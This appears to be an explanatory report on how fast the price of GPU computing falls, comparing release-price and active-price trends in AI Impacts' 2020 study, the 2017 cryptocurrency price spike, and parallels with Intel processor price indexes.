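# GPU price per FLOP/s: how release prices and active prices change the expected fall in the cost of compute

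## What price per FLOP/s measures and how a yearly rate becomes a tenfold time

The price per FLOP/s of a graphics processing unit (GPU) is the price of the chip divided by the number of calculations it can do each second. Researchers use this ratio to track how fast computing power gets cheaper. It matters a good deal for forecasts of AI because chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

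Published estimates of how long it takes for the same computing power to cost a tenth as much range from about 4 years to about 17. Computing power that costs $100 million in 2026 would therefore cost $10 million in about 2030 by the shortest estimate and in about 2043 by the longest.

The shortest and longest estimates of the tenfold time, 4 and 17 years, both come from *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts. The 17-year estimate uses the prices shops charged over time and a common kind of arithmetic, for which launch prices gave 12.5 years. The 4-year estimate uses launch prices and a narrower kind of arithmetic that AI uses heavily. Other estimates fall in between. In 2022 Epoch AI listed tenfold times of 5 to 14.7 years from earlier studies of GPUs and other processors, and calculated 8.2 years from its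 own set of 470 GPUs. Much of this spread arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

### The chip and its speed

A GPU is a chip that applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw computer graphics. A University of Illinois course text compares the design to a kitchen where all the cooks follow each instruction as it is called out, but can make different dishes by using different ingredients. The design works badly for programs with many choices, because different numbers may then need different instructions.

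GPUs are well suited to training AI models. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out that the core of the work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A GPU can compute many entries of the result at once because it has far more processing units than an ordinary processor. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were not developed from GPUs, but they do the same job, and recent studies of AI hardware often include them.

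A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the speed of a chip, measured as the number of these operations it does per second. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) illustrates the difference with Grok 3, a language model from xAI. Training it took about 460 billion petaFLOP, where a petaFLOP is a quadrillion FLOP. A single RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, would do 1.1 million petaFLOP in a year at full capacity, so it would have needed about 420,000 years to train Grok 3.

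The price per FLOP/s is the price of computing speed, a bit like an engine's price per horsepower. The cost of one calculation also depends on how many years the chip runs and how heavily its owner uses it.

The speed in the ratio is nearly always peak FLOP/s, the maximum on the maker's specification sheet. Makers get it by multiplication. AI Impacts reproduces the sum for Nvidia's K40m, an older datacenter GPU, doing arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. The chip has 15 blocks with 64 arithmetic units each. Every unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock ticks 745 million times a second:

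15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million = 1.43 trillion FLOP/s

Real workloads do not reach the peak. One reason, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, is that Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock speed that the chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Another reason is that the speed of the arithmetic units has grown much more quickly than that of the memory that feeds them, so the units can sit idle until data arrives. Researchers still use peak figures because they are available for every chip back to the 2000s, and no single benchmark covers all of those chips.

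A price based on peak speed gives the wrong rate of decline only if the share of peak speed that real work achieves changes over time. If that share were 40% every year, the true price of useful speed would be two and a half times the published price, but it would fall at the same rate.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, such as 32 for FP32 and 16 for FP16. Arithmetic is generally faster with fewer bits, so a price per FLOP/s means little unless the reader knows the precision.

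### Release, active and rental prices

The release price is the price of a GPU model when it first goes on sale. The active price is what the same model sells for at a later date, for example after a retailer has marked it down. The rental price is the price of using one GPU for an hour. It has to cover housing the GPU, repairing it and the provider's profit, as well as the GPU itself.

Epoch AI's hardware database lists Nvidia's A100, a datacenter chip from 2020, at a release price of $15,000 and a peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. Dividing the price by the peak performance gives about $790 per trillion FLOP/s. Some studies instead report price-performance, which divides performance by price and is about 1.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar for the A100.

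Active prices reflect price changes after a card's release. For example, the Radeon HD 5850, a consumer graphics card, had a release price of $259, but AI Impacts found when checking its price data that the card sold for $184.90 in March 2011. Its computing speed was unchanged, so its price per FLOP/s had fallen by 29%.

Active prices can also rise. In September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, cost over €5,200 in Germany against a list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reports a US price of $5,090. A series built on release prices would still record the card at its list price.

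Release prices are uncertain for the chips that AI companies buy. Nvidia does not usually announce a retail price for its top datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than a published figure, and they dropped roughly a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they lacked prices. Epoch AI takes its release prices from hardware catalogues, news reports and other documents. These prices leave out bulk discounts, so a company ordering a hundred thousand chips probably paid a different price.

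Studies also differ in what the price covers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) counts only the purchase price of the GPU, not electricity, cooling or buildings. In one chart, Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the wiring and casing.

### Adjusting for inflation

A dollar bought more in 2011 than in 2026, so the difference between GPU prices from those two years partly reflects inflation. To remove this effect, researchers restate every price in the dollars of one chosen year. Most adjust prices using the US consumer price index, which tracks what households pay for a broad range of goods and services.

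Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of household goods and is an odd fit for datacenter chips. Its team says it debated the choice. No index exists for the particular things AI investment buys, so the team settled for one that reflects what else the buyer could have bought with the same money, though not how much computing the money bought. Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in its server-based chart. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices for inflation, so that readers could apply whichever index they prefer.

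### From a yearly rate to a tenfold time

Suppose the price per FLOP/s falls by a share *d* every year. After *t* years the price is (1 − *d*)^*t* of what it was. Setting this equal to one tenth and taking logarithms gives the tenfold time:

tenfold time = ln 10 / −ln(1 − *d*)

The number of years a price takes to fall tenfold is ln 10, or 2.303, divided by a number that depends on the yearly rate. For a price that falls 17% a year, that number is −ln 0.83, or 0.186, so the tenfold fall takes 12.4 years.

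Studies that report price-performance give a growth rate *g* instead, the yearly increase in FLOP/s per dollar. Then:

tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*)

yearly fall in price = *g* / (1 + *g*)

If a dollar buys 30% more speed than it did last year, the speed that a dollar bought last year now costs 1/1.3 of a dollar, or 77 cents, which is a fall of 23%. At that yearly rate, the price falls tenfold in 8.8 years. Mistaking the 30% gain for a 30% fall in price would give 6.5 years.

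The same slip can make two results look further apart than they are. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that FP32 performance per dollar grew 31% a year, and they cite work by Baily and colleagues in which the price per unit of performance fell about 24% a year. The two teams looked at different sets of chips and measured performance differently, but they found the same rate, because 31% growth in performance per dollar is equivalent to a fall of about 24% in the price per unit of performance.

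Doubling times are the third common form. A tenfold change takes 3.32 doublings, so multiplying a doubling time by 3.32 gives the tenfold time. The 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found in its 470 GPUs becomes 8.17 years. Some authors prefer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and the tenfold time is then one divided by the rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives its newest estimate in all three forms: 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Because these figures are rounded, they convert to tenfold times between 5.6 and 5.9 years, so the first decimal of a tenfold time is not very reliable.

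All seven rates in the table come from published work. AI Impacts reported falls in price, while the other three sources reported growth in price-performance. Those sources are Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), written for Epoch AI; Del Sozzo and colleagues, for FP16; and the newest Epoch AI estimate, which averages over chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in price per FLOP/s | Yearly growth in FLOP/s per dollar | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
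|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, active prices, FP32 | 13% | 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| AI Impacts, release prices, FP32 | 17% | 20% | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| Rahman, leading AI chips | 23% | 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| AI Impacts, release prices, FP16 | 26% | 35% | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, release prices, FP16 | 29% | 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, average over chips bought | 33% | 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| AI Impacts, release prices, FP16 multiply-and-add | 46% | 85% | 1.1 | 3.7 |

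The top two rows differ by four percentage points a year, which changes the tenfold time by four years. At the bottom of the table, going from 46% to 50% shortens it by only about five months. The result is more sensitive at slow rates because the formula then divides by a small number, so a small error in that number changes the result a lot.

Adjusting for inflation also changes the tenfold time more when the trend is slow. Epoch AI gets 49% yearly growth with inflation adjustment and 45% without it, which gives tenfold times of 5.8 and 6.2 years. If a GPU price falls 13% a year before adjustment and inflation is 3%, the adjusted price falls 15.5% a year, and the tenfold time drops from 16.5 years to 13.6. Before comparing two slow trends, it is worth checking that both are adjusted for inflation in the same way.

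### Where the yearly rate comes from

Most of these rates come from a fitted line. The researcher plots the logarithm of the ratio against time and fits a straight line to the points, since steady percentage growth looks straight on such a plot. In the notation of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the line has slope β, the yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β. The tenfold time is therefore ln 10/β.

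Calculating a tenfold time from just two chips is quicker but can be badly misleading. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, yet the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to an Epoch AI overview. That improvement over six years gives a tenfold time of 4.9 years. The same overview finds that computation per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations, which gives a tenfold time of 8.3 years. Both figures can be right, but the 4.9-year figure describes only two flagship products.

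Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which corresponds to 7.5 to 4.5 years for a tenfold fall in price per FLOP/s. That interval assumes one steady rate, but price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a pace at which a tenfold gain takes about 40 years. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes 3.3 years. Over the whole three years it rose about two and a half times, so the 5.8-year estimate for a tenfold gain is an extrapolation from a much smaller change.

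## The AI Impacts study that compared release and active prices

The 17-year estimate grew out of an earlier test of a rule of thumb. For about 25 years, the computing power that a dollar buys had grown tenfold roughly every four years, and AI forecasters often assumed that this would continue. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) tested that assumption on recent GPUs and found a much slower fall in price. Launch prices and peak FP32 speeds from Wikipedia implied that speed per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The study also used archived lists of the best-value GPUs from Passmark, a website that runs its own speed test on GPUs and lists their selling prices. Speed per dollar on those lists had doubled every 3.7 years, which implied tenfold growth every 12 years. Because the lists could include older cards that had come down in price, the 12-year figure already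 uses a kind of active price.

Data errors can easily distort trends over so few years. Grace (2017) explains in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* that a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can still be visible when single points are off by a factor of a thousand, but errors that large can completely hide a few years of progress. AI Impacts also warned that its researchers had found mistakes by checking results that seemed implausible. Any remaining mistakes would therefore tend to be in results that seemed plausible to them.

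In March 2020 AI Impacts published a new study, written mainly by Asya Bergal, with far more price data. Bergal calculated separate trends for release prices and active prices for each of three kinds of calculation: FP32, FP16 and fused multiply-adds in FP16. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Tensor cores, the parts of a chip that handle matrix arithmetic, perform only this operation.

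### Release prices

Bergal took peak speeds, release dates and launch prices mostly from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and from TechPowerUp, a website with a large database of graphics cards. Bergal found more GPUs by searching the web for popular GPUs and for GPUs popular in deep learning. The study included anything labeled "GPU". All prices are in 2019 dollars.

GPUs on sale at the same time vary widely in price per FLOP/s. Bergal wanted to track the cheapest computing power, so the study used a running minimum, which keeps only the GPU with the lowest price per FLOP/s in each successive ten-day period. The yearly rate comes from an exponential curve fitted to those minimums. Bergal left out the first point, from 2007, because the data for that time were so sparse that the cheapest GPU on sale was probably missing. Including that point would have made the early fall look steeper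 than it was.

For FP32, the cheapest release price per FLOP/s fell about 17% a year between November 2007 and January 2020, a rate that gives a tenfold fall in 12.5 years. The lowest price reached $0.03 per billion FLOP/s in 2017, and Bergal found no later GPU with a lower price per FLOP/s. Prices had been flat before, between early 2009 and 2011, so Bergal did not take the pause after 2017 as proof of a lasting slowdown.

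One overlooked card can change a running minimum, and Bergal suspected that the dataset lacked many GPUs because prices or speeds for many popular models were hard to find. AI Impacts therefore offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people, many of them interested in computers, who could name a GPU with a lower price per FLOP/s. Nobody had claimed the money after two months. A $20 prize would not make many people search for long, but a winning answer needed only a launch price and a specification sheet, so the lack of claims is some evidence that the dataset had not missed a GPU with a lower price per FLOP/s.

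AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) also gives the $0.03 figure, among estimates the group made in November 2017. The group calls it an underestimate because peak speeds overstate real performance by anywhere from a little to a factor of ten, so the cheapest useful computing cost between $0.03 and $0.30 per billion FLOP/s. In 2015 the group had estimated about $3 for GPU computing. It attributed most of the difference to error and noise, not to a fall in prices over those two years. A constant error would not change the yearly rate at which prices fall, so that rate is much more certain than the price level.

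Nvidia's A100 datacenter chip cost about 26 times as much per FLOP/s as a card at $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, or $30 per trillion. A price series based on the cheapest cards therefore covers a different part of the market from the one where AI companies buy most of their chips.

The data for FP16 begin in September 2014, because few earlier GPUs supported it. The cheapest release price per FP16 FLOP/s fell about 26% a year, a rate that would cut it tenfold in roughly 8 years. For fused multiply-adds, it fell 46% a year, or tenfold in about 4 years, though Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* counts only nine data points behind this trend.

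### Active prices

The active prices come from Passmark's pages on individual cards. Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020 and guessed that these were most of the popular models. Passmark appeared to get its prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Some of the 352 GPUs were missing from Bergal's list for release prices, so a script copied all the peak speeds from TechPowerUp instead. The release and active trends therefore come from different sets of cards.

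Matching cards between the two websites took some judgement. Passmark sometimes listed two cards under one name, such as the Radeon R9 290X and 390X, and Bergal then nearly always used the speed of the older or weaker card. None of the ambiguous cards were among the cheapest, so these choices probably had little effect on the result.

The raw prices contained short dips in which a GPU was on sale very cheaply. Bergal checked some of these dips at random, and they seemed to come from single cards or very small batches. The low prices were real, but an AI project could not buy enough GPUs at them. Bergal therefore removed the cheapest 5% of prices per FLOP/s in every ten-day period and used the lowest remaining price. If the prices were spread evenly over the nine years, each period had about 118 of them, and the rule removed about six. For FP16, which had fewer prices, the periods lasted 30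 days.

Bergal then fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the FP32 minimums, and both fitted fairly well. Bergal used the exponential curve because computing prices have followed one in the past. The choice affects any forecast, since the time a price takes to fall tenfold is constant only if the fall is exponential. A price that drops by the same number of dollars every year would eventually reach zero.

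Bergal used the bootstrap to estimate how precise the result was. This method draws a random sample from the data points, in which some points appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 16.3 to 18.1 years for FP32.

That interval is probably too narrow. A card that is the best value this week is usually still good value next week, so neighbouring points carry much of the same information. A simple bootstrap treats every point as independent, so it overstates the amount of evidence. The interval also reflects only the scatter within Passmark's data, and a different source of prices could give a result well outside it.

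### The results and the headline figures

The table shows how long the price in each series takes to fall tenfold, with the yearly fall in brackets. The last column leaves out 2017 onwards, when demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up.

| Calculation | Release prices | Active prices | 95% interval for active prices | Active prices to the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years (17%) | 17 years (13%) | 16.3 to 18.1 years | 16 years (13%) |
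| FP16 | 8 years (26%) | 10 years (21%) | 8.8 to 11 years | 8 years (14%, which does not match) |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 years (46%) | 4.5 years (40%) | 4 to 5.2 years | not calculated |

The active series begin in March 2011 for FP32 and January 2015 for FP16. All series except those in the last column end in January 2020. The 17 and 16 years for FP32 both give a yearly fall of 13% after rounding.

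The price per FLOP/s fell more slowly using active prices than release prices in all three calculations. The difference was largest for FP32, where a tenfold fall took 17 years using active prices and 12.5 years using release prices. At those rates, a decade cuts the price to about a quarter using active prices and about a sixth using release prices.

Some of these estimated times for a tenfold fall are longer than the period of data they are based on. At 13% a year, the active price of FP32 fell by a factor of about 3.4 between March 2011 and January 2020. The 17-year estimate holds only if that pace continues for almost as long again. The active price of FP16 fell by a factor of about 3.2 in five years. The price for fused multiply-adds did fall more than tenfold within the period covered, but part of that fall happened all at once, when certain new GPUs with tensor cores cut the price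 to about a third.

AI Impacts preferred the active prices because they are probably closer to what buyers paid. Buyers can choose an older card that has become cheaper, which release prices don't reflect. Bergal's example is the GTX 1060, a gaming card from 2016 that Reddit users still recommended for deep learning years later. The study's headline figures of 17, 10 and 5 years, which it presents as a guess, are therefore the three active-price results, with the 4.5 years for fused multiply-adds rounded up.

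The case for active prices is good for people who buy one or two cards from a shop, but weaker for the companies that train the largest AI models, which mostly buy new datacenter chips in bulk. Bergal saw this problem and wrote that bulk prices might be more interesting to track.

### The cryptocurrency boom of 2017

Active prices rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributes to cryptocurrency miners. Miners earn new coins by having their computers do repetitive calculations, and GPUs were good at the calculations for Ether. The price of Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022).

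Cryptocurrency miners bought the same cards as gamers. Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52% higher in the second quarter of its 2018 financial year, in mid-2017, than a year earlier, and the company had information that mining was a significant reason. Nvidia did not tell investors this at the time, and in 2022 it agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. According to *GPU market declined seasonally in Q4*, Dow's market report from Jon Peddie Research, miners bought over three million graphics boards worth $776 million in 2017.

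Before the cryptocurrency boom, Nvidia's newest gaming cards occasionally went on sale on Amazon after their release, as usual. PC Gamer's *Even without price gouging, most Nvidia graphics cards cost more now* uses price histories to show that their prices crept back up from mid-2017. Some mid-range and high-end cards doubled in price that summer, and shops had almost no stock of two popular models for more than a month. By February 2018, the cards miners liked best cost two or three times their normal price, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect*. AMD's Vega 56, which should have cost $400, sold for about $1,000. Electronics360's *Cryptocurrency Boom is Driving GPU Prices Sky-high* (2018) lists a GTX 1070 at nearly $800, against a suggested price of $380.

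Supply could not catch up quickly because card makers order their chips months ahead, and the factories have limited capacity and other customers to serve. Makers also had reason not to expand. Tom's Hardware points out that demand from miners was too unpredictable to plan for.

GPU prices continued to move with the price of Ether for some time afterwards, a link that AI Impacts noted in later work on GPUs. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) found that second-hand prices of the GPUs most efficient at mining Ether were correlated with the currency's daily returns.

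Release prices don't reflect any of this, but active prices do, and a rise near the end of a falling series flattens the fitted curve. Miners also look for a lot of computing per dollar, so the cards they bought up were probably among those that set the running minimum.

The boom nevertheless explains little of the slow FP32 trend. When Bergal used only prices up to the end of 2016, the estimated time for the price per FLOP/s to fall tenfold was 16 years instead of 17. The note supporting the 16-year figure cites a spreadsheet cell labeled "2015 to 2016", although the text describes a trend that starts in 2011. The label may be left over from the FP16 calculation, which did cover 2015 and 2016.

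For FP16 before the boom, the study reports a yearly fall of 14% and a tenfold time of 8 years, which are inconsistent. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall would take about 15 years, and shortening that to 8 years would require a fall of about 25% a year. The 8 years is more plausible, because a tenfold time of 15 years before the boom and 10 years with the boom included would mean that the price per FLOP/s fell faster while miners were driving GPU prices up. Either estimate is uncertain, because two years contain only about 24 periods of 30 days. The headline figure of 10 years uses all the data up to January 2020 and does not depend on the pre-boom estimate.

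### How well the 17-year figure holds up

Bergal tested whether the gap between 12.5 and 17 years arose only because the release data began more than three years earlier. Release prices from 2011 to 2019 alone gave a tenfold time of 13.5 years, so the different starting dates account for about one year of the 4.5-year gap.

Part of the rest could have come from a mistake in the earliest active prices, so Bergal looked at the card that set the minimum at the start. This was the Radeon HD 5850, and Passmark's other prices for the card were consistent with its 29% drop since release. At the start of 2011, the lowest active price was about $0.10 per billion FLOP/s and the lowest release price about $0.135, so the active series had less far to fall. (The study's note gives these figures as dollars per FLOPS, but they make sense only as dollars per million.)

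The release trend depends on the end date. The release price fell by a factor of 4.5, from $0.135 at the start of 2011 to $0.03 in mid-2017, and then stayed flat until January 2020. The tenfold time is about 10 years if the series stops in mid-2017 and about 14 years if it runs to January 2020. This is a rough calculation from two points, but the 14-year figure is close to Bergal's fitted 13.5 years, and the calculation suggests that a study from 2017 would have found a noticeably faster trend in the same release prices.

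Another set of active prices gave a more worrying result. Bergal found 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs between 2013 and 2018 on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The prices came from three price-comparison websites. They gave a tenfold time of about 12 years on their own and about 16 years when combined with the Passmark prices. The 12-year result is far outside the interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years and close to the result from release prices.

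Bergal had reasons to distrust the Kaggle data. For example, they include very cheap FirePro S7150 cards on sale in 2014, although that card came out in 2016. One of the sellers also listed several other GPUs at clearly wrong prices. A falsely low price makes the fall look slower if it comes early in the series and faster if it comes late. The Kaggle prices also cover a shorter period than Passmark's. Bergal used them only as a check, and was somewhat reassured that Passmark's prices for 2013 to 2018 looked roughly like a subset of Kaggle's when plotted.

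In the larger price collection, the price per FLOP/s took about 12 years to fall tenfold, compared with 17 years in the 2020 study's Passmark data. The 2017 assessment also found a tenfold fall in 12 years using archived Passmark lists, but the two 12-year results are not directly comparable because the 2017 assessment covered a shorter period and used Passmark's own speed test instead of peak FLOP/s. Since two of AI Impacts' three attempts to track FP32-era GPUs at later selling prices gave about 12 years, the finding that active prices fall more slowly than release prices depends heavily on the 2020 Passmark data.

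AI Impacts lists this reliance on Passmark as its first caveat. Passmark appeared to look only at Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and probably only at their US sites. Bergal guessed that prices elsewhere would not differ enough to change the general trend much.

It was also unclear how Passmark recorded prices. Its entries came at irregular intervals, which could mean that it checked prices irregularly, or that it checked regularly and recorded only large changes. In the second case, periods of rapid change would be overrepresented in the data. Bergal also counted each price only on the day of its entry, so a card that stayed cheap for months without a new entry would drop out of the running minimum while shops were still selling it.

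The price data didn't include quantities, so a low price could apply to thousands of cards or only a few, and removing the cheapest 5% is only a rough way to tell these cases apart. Bergal also didn't know how closely shop prices track what companies pay for bulk orders. Bergal suggested that a better study would start from a large collection of price-comparison data, like the one on Kaggle, and use a consistent rule to remove false prices.

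## Why release prices and active prices can give different rates

In the AI Impacts data, the FP32 price per FLOP/s fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years using active prices, and tenfold every 12.5 years using release prices. We might expect active prices to fall faster instead, because shops usually mark GPUs down as they age.

Markdowns on old cards make computing power cheaper at any given time, but they make its price fall faster only if they get deeper over the years.

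### Constant and changing discounts

To separate the two effects, divide the lowest active price per FLOP/s on a given date by the lowest release price up to that date. The result is a discount factor, so that:

lowest active price = lowest release price × discount factor

A factor of 0.75 means that the lowest price per FLOP/s in shops is 25% below the lowest release price per FLOP/s so far. The two prices can belong to different cards. In a shortage, the factor can rise above 1 because shops charge more than the release price.

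If the active price is 0.75 times the release price every year, both prices fall by the same percentage. They take different times to fall tenfold only if that factor changes over the period.

Suppose a company launches a card in 2010 that costs $400 and does 2 trillion FLOP/s, or $200 per trillion. In 2014 it replaces this card with one that costs the same but does 4 trillion FLOP/s, or $100 per trillion. The release price per FLOP/s has halved in four years, which gives a tenfold time of 13.3 years.

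In 2011, a year after its launch, shops sell the first card for $300, or $150 per trillion FLOP/s. The trend in active prices from 2011 to 2015 then depends on what shops charge for the second card in 2015, a year after its launch.

| Shop price of the second card in 2015 | Discount from launch price | Active price per trillion FLOP/s | Fall since 2011 | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 40% | $60 | 60% | 10.1 years |
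| $300 | 25% | $75 | 50% | 13.3 years |
| $360 | 10% | $90 | 40% | 18.0 years |

A buyer in 2015 still pays 10% less than the release price. The active-price trend is slower only because the discount was larger in 2011.

The same calculation works for any period. If the release price has a tenfold time of *R* years, and the discount factor goes from *k*₁ to *k*₂ over *n* years, then:

active tenfold time = *n* / (*n*/*R* − log₁₀(*k*₂/*k*₁))

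The release price falls by *n*/*R* powers of ten, and the logarithm is the part of that fall that buyers lose when the discount shrinks.

### The Radeon HD 5850 and the FP32 gap

FP32 active prices started at a large discount to release prices. In early 2011, the lowest active price was about $0.10 per billion FLOP/s and the lowest release price was $0.135, a discount factor of 0.74.

The specifications of the Radeon HD 5850, the card with the lowest active price, confirm that AI Impacts mislabeled the unit in its note on these prices. The card launched at $259 with a peak of 2.09 trillion FLOP/s, according to the launch review *AMD's Radeon HD 5870* (Smith, 2009). At its March 2011 price of $184.90, it cost about $0.088 per billion FLOP/s. That is about $0.10 in the 2019 dollars that AI Impacts uses, because US consumer prices rose about 14% between then and 2019.

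Release prices from 2011 to 2019 had a tenfold time of 13.5 years. Over the 8.8 years from March 2011 to January 2020, that is a fall of 0.65 powers of ten, from $0.135 to $0.030. Now suppose that the discount had vanished by 2020, so that the lowest active price was also $0.030. Active prices had started at $0.10, so they fell by 0.13 powers of ten less:

8.8 / (0.65 − 0.13) ≈ 17 years

This matches the published result, but it is only an illustration. Bergal did not track the discount over time or test whether it shrank. The timing of any shrinkage also matters, because the study fitted a line to all the points. If the discount had disappeared in a single jump halfway through, the fitted line would give about 19 years.

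Individual cards can change by this much. The price of the HD 5850 rose about five weeks after it went on sale. Smith (2009), in *Radeon 5800 Series*, reported that the share of usable chips from TSMC, which manufactured them, had dropped from 60% to 40%. AMD now expected the card to sell for $279, and Smith thought $300 was more realistic. If $300 was right, the card's discount factor fell from about 1.16 in November 2009 to 0.71 in March 2011. This change is larger than the one needed to explain the FP32 gap, and in the opposite direction.

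Tenfold times can also make a large change in the discount look small. For fused multiply-adds in FP16, the price per FLOP/s fell 46% a year at release prices and 40% a year at active prices. At those rates, the ratio of active to release prices rises by a factor of about 1.7 in five years. For FP32, that ratio rose by a factor of only about 1.35 in nearly nine years. Yet the tenfold times for fused multiply-adds differ by less than a year, because a change in the yearly rate has little effect on the tenfold time when prices fall so fast.

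### Other explanations for the gap

The different starting dates and the rise in GPU prices in 2017 each account for only about one year of the gap. The 2017 rise fits the discount explanation, because cards selling above their launch price raise the discount factor.

Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of active prices but not of release prices. This raises the active price but does not by itself slow its fall. If the lowest remaining price were always 10% above the bargains that Bergal removed, trimming would raise the price by the same proportion every year and leave the rate of fall unchanged. Trimming would slow the fall only if bargains became deeper or more common over the years. Bergal does not report how long the untrimmed prices took to fall tenfold, so the size of this effect is unknown.

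The two series also used different sets of cards. A missing card matters only if it would have been the cheapest per FLOP/s at some point. For example, if Passmark had no price for a recent card with a very low price per FLOP/s, the active series would end too high and its fall would look too slow. Calculating both trends from the same cards would show whether the different sets affected the rates, but Bergal did not report doing so.

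The choice of price source is a more serious problem. The less reliable Kaggle prices, taken alone, imply a tenfold fall about every 12 years, which is faster than the 13.5 years for release prices. If the Kaggle figure is right, discounts grew, and there is no slower fall in active prices to explain. A shrinking discount could explain a slower fall, but it is not evidence that one happened.

### How Intel's list prices hid a fall

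Government statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation for computer processors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices producers receive. For processors, the Bureau used a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period and averages the changes. A new product affects the index only from its second period on sale.

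Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give an example of what a matched-model index misses. Intel sold its i3-2100 processor for $120 from early 2011 until early 2013, then replaced it with the i3-3210 for $117. The new chip was slightly faster and used less power. A matched-model index would record no change, because neither chip's price changed while it was on sale.

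This did not matter much while Intel kept cutting the prices of its older chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors. Intel cut the list price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release. It did the same for about 60% of models from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell whether Intel really stopped cutting prices or gave large customers discounts that did not appear on the list.

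Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a given level of quality changes. It can use new products straight away because it compares different products after adjusting for their quality. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted this equation to the prices:

ln(price) = α + β × ln(performance) + δ × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The number β measures how strongly price rises with performance, and δ is the change in the natural log of price between the two years at the same performance. For 2010 to 2011, δ was −1.027. Since e^−1.027 is 0.36, the price of a given level of performance fell about 64% in one year.

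Their preferred version uses only prices from each chip's first year on sale. If Intel gave hidden discounts on older chips, later list prices would be higher than what buyers paid. If it didn't, older chips became poor value and probably sold badly, but an index without sales figures would still give them as much weight as popular new ones. The table compares the yearly fall in each index.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
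|---|---|---|---|
| Official Producer Price Index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, all list prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, first year on sale | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, first quarter on sale | 54% | 46% | 47% |

While Intel was cutting the prices of older chips, the official index fell slightly faster than the preferred hedonic index. After the cuts became rare, the official index's decline slowed to 6% a year. At that rate, prices take 37 years to fall tenfold, compared with 4.2 years at the preferred index's rate of 42% a year.

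The Intel case supports the idea that a change in how sellers price old products can change a measured trend. It does not directly explain the FP32 gap, because the AI Impacts active series is not a matched-model index. That series uses the cheapest card on sale in each period, so a better new card lowers it as soon as the card's price appears in the data.

### How large the hidden fall was

The official statisticians accepted part of this criticism, but not the 42% figure. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, agreed that the matched-model index had missed quality improvements after 2009. The Bureau began using a hedonic model for desktop processors in January 2018.

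Sawyer and So used the same method and similar data and found a fall of 45% a year. The benchmark they used for this result mainly measures how fast a processor does one task at a time. Three Intel chips scored 73, 71 and 72 on it but cost $117, $339 and $999, largely because the more expensive ones have more cores and can do more tasks at once. With a benchmark that measures many tasks at once, the fall was 30% a year. But Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results from the two benchmarks.

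When Sawyer and So used both benchmarks and seven other features of the chips, the fall was only 9% a year. They then tried all 512 possible combinations of the nine variables and found that the average fall was 14% and the 45% result was the steepest.

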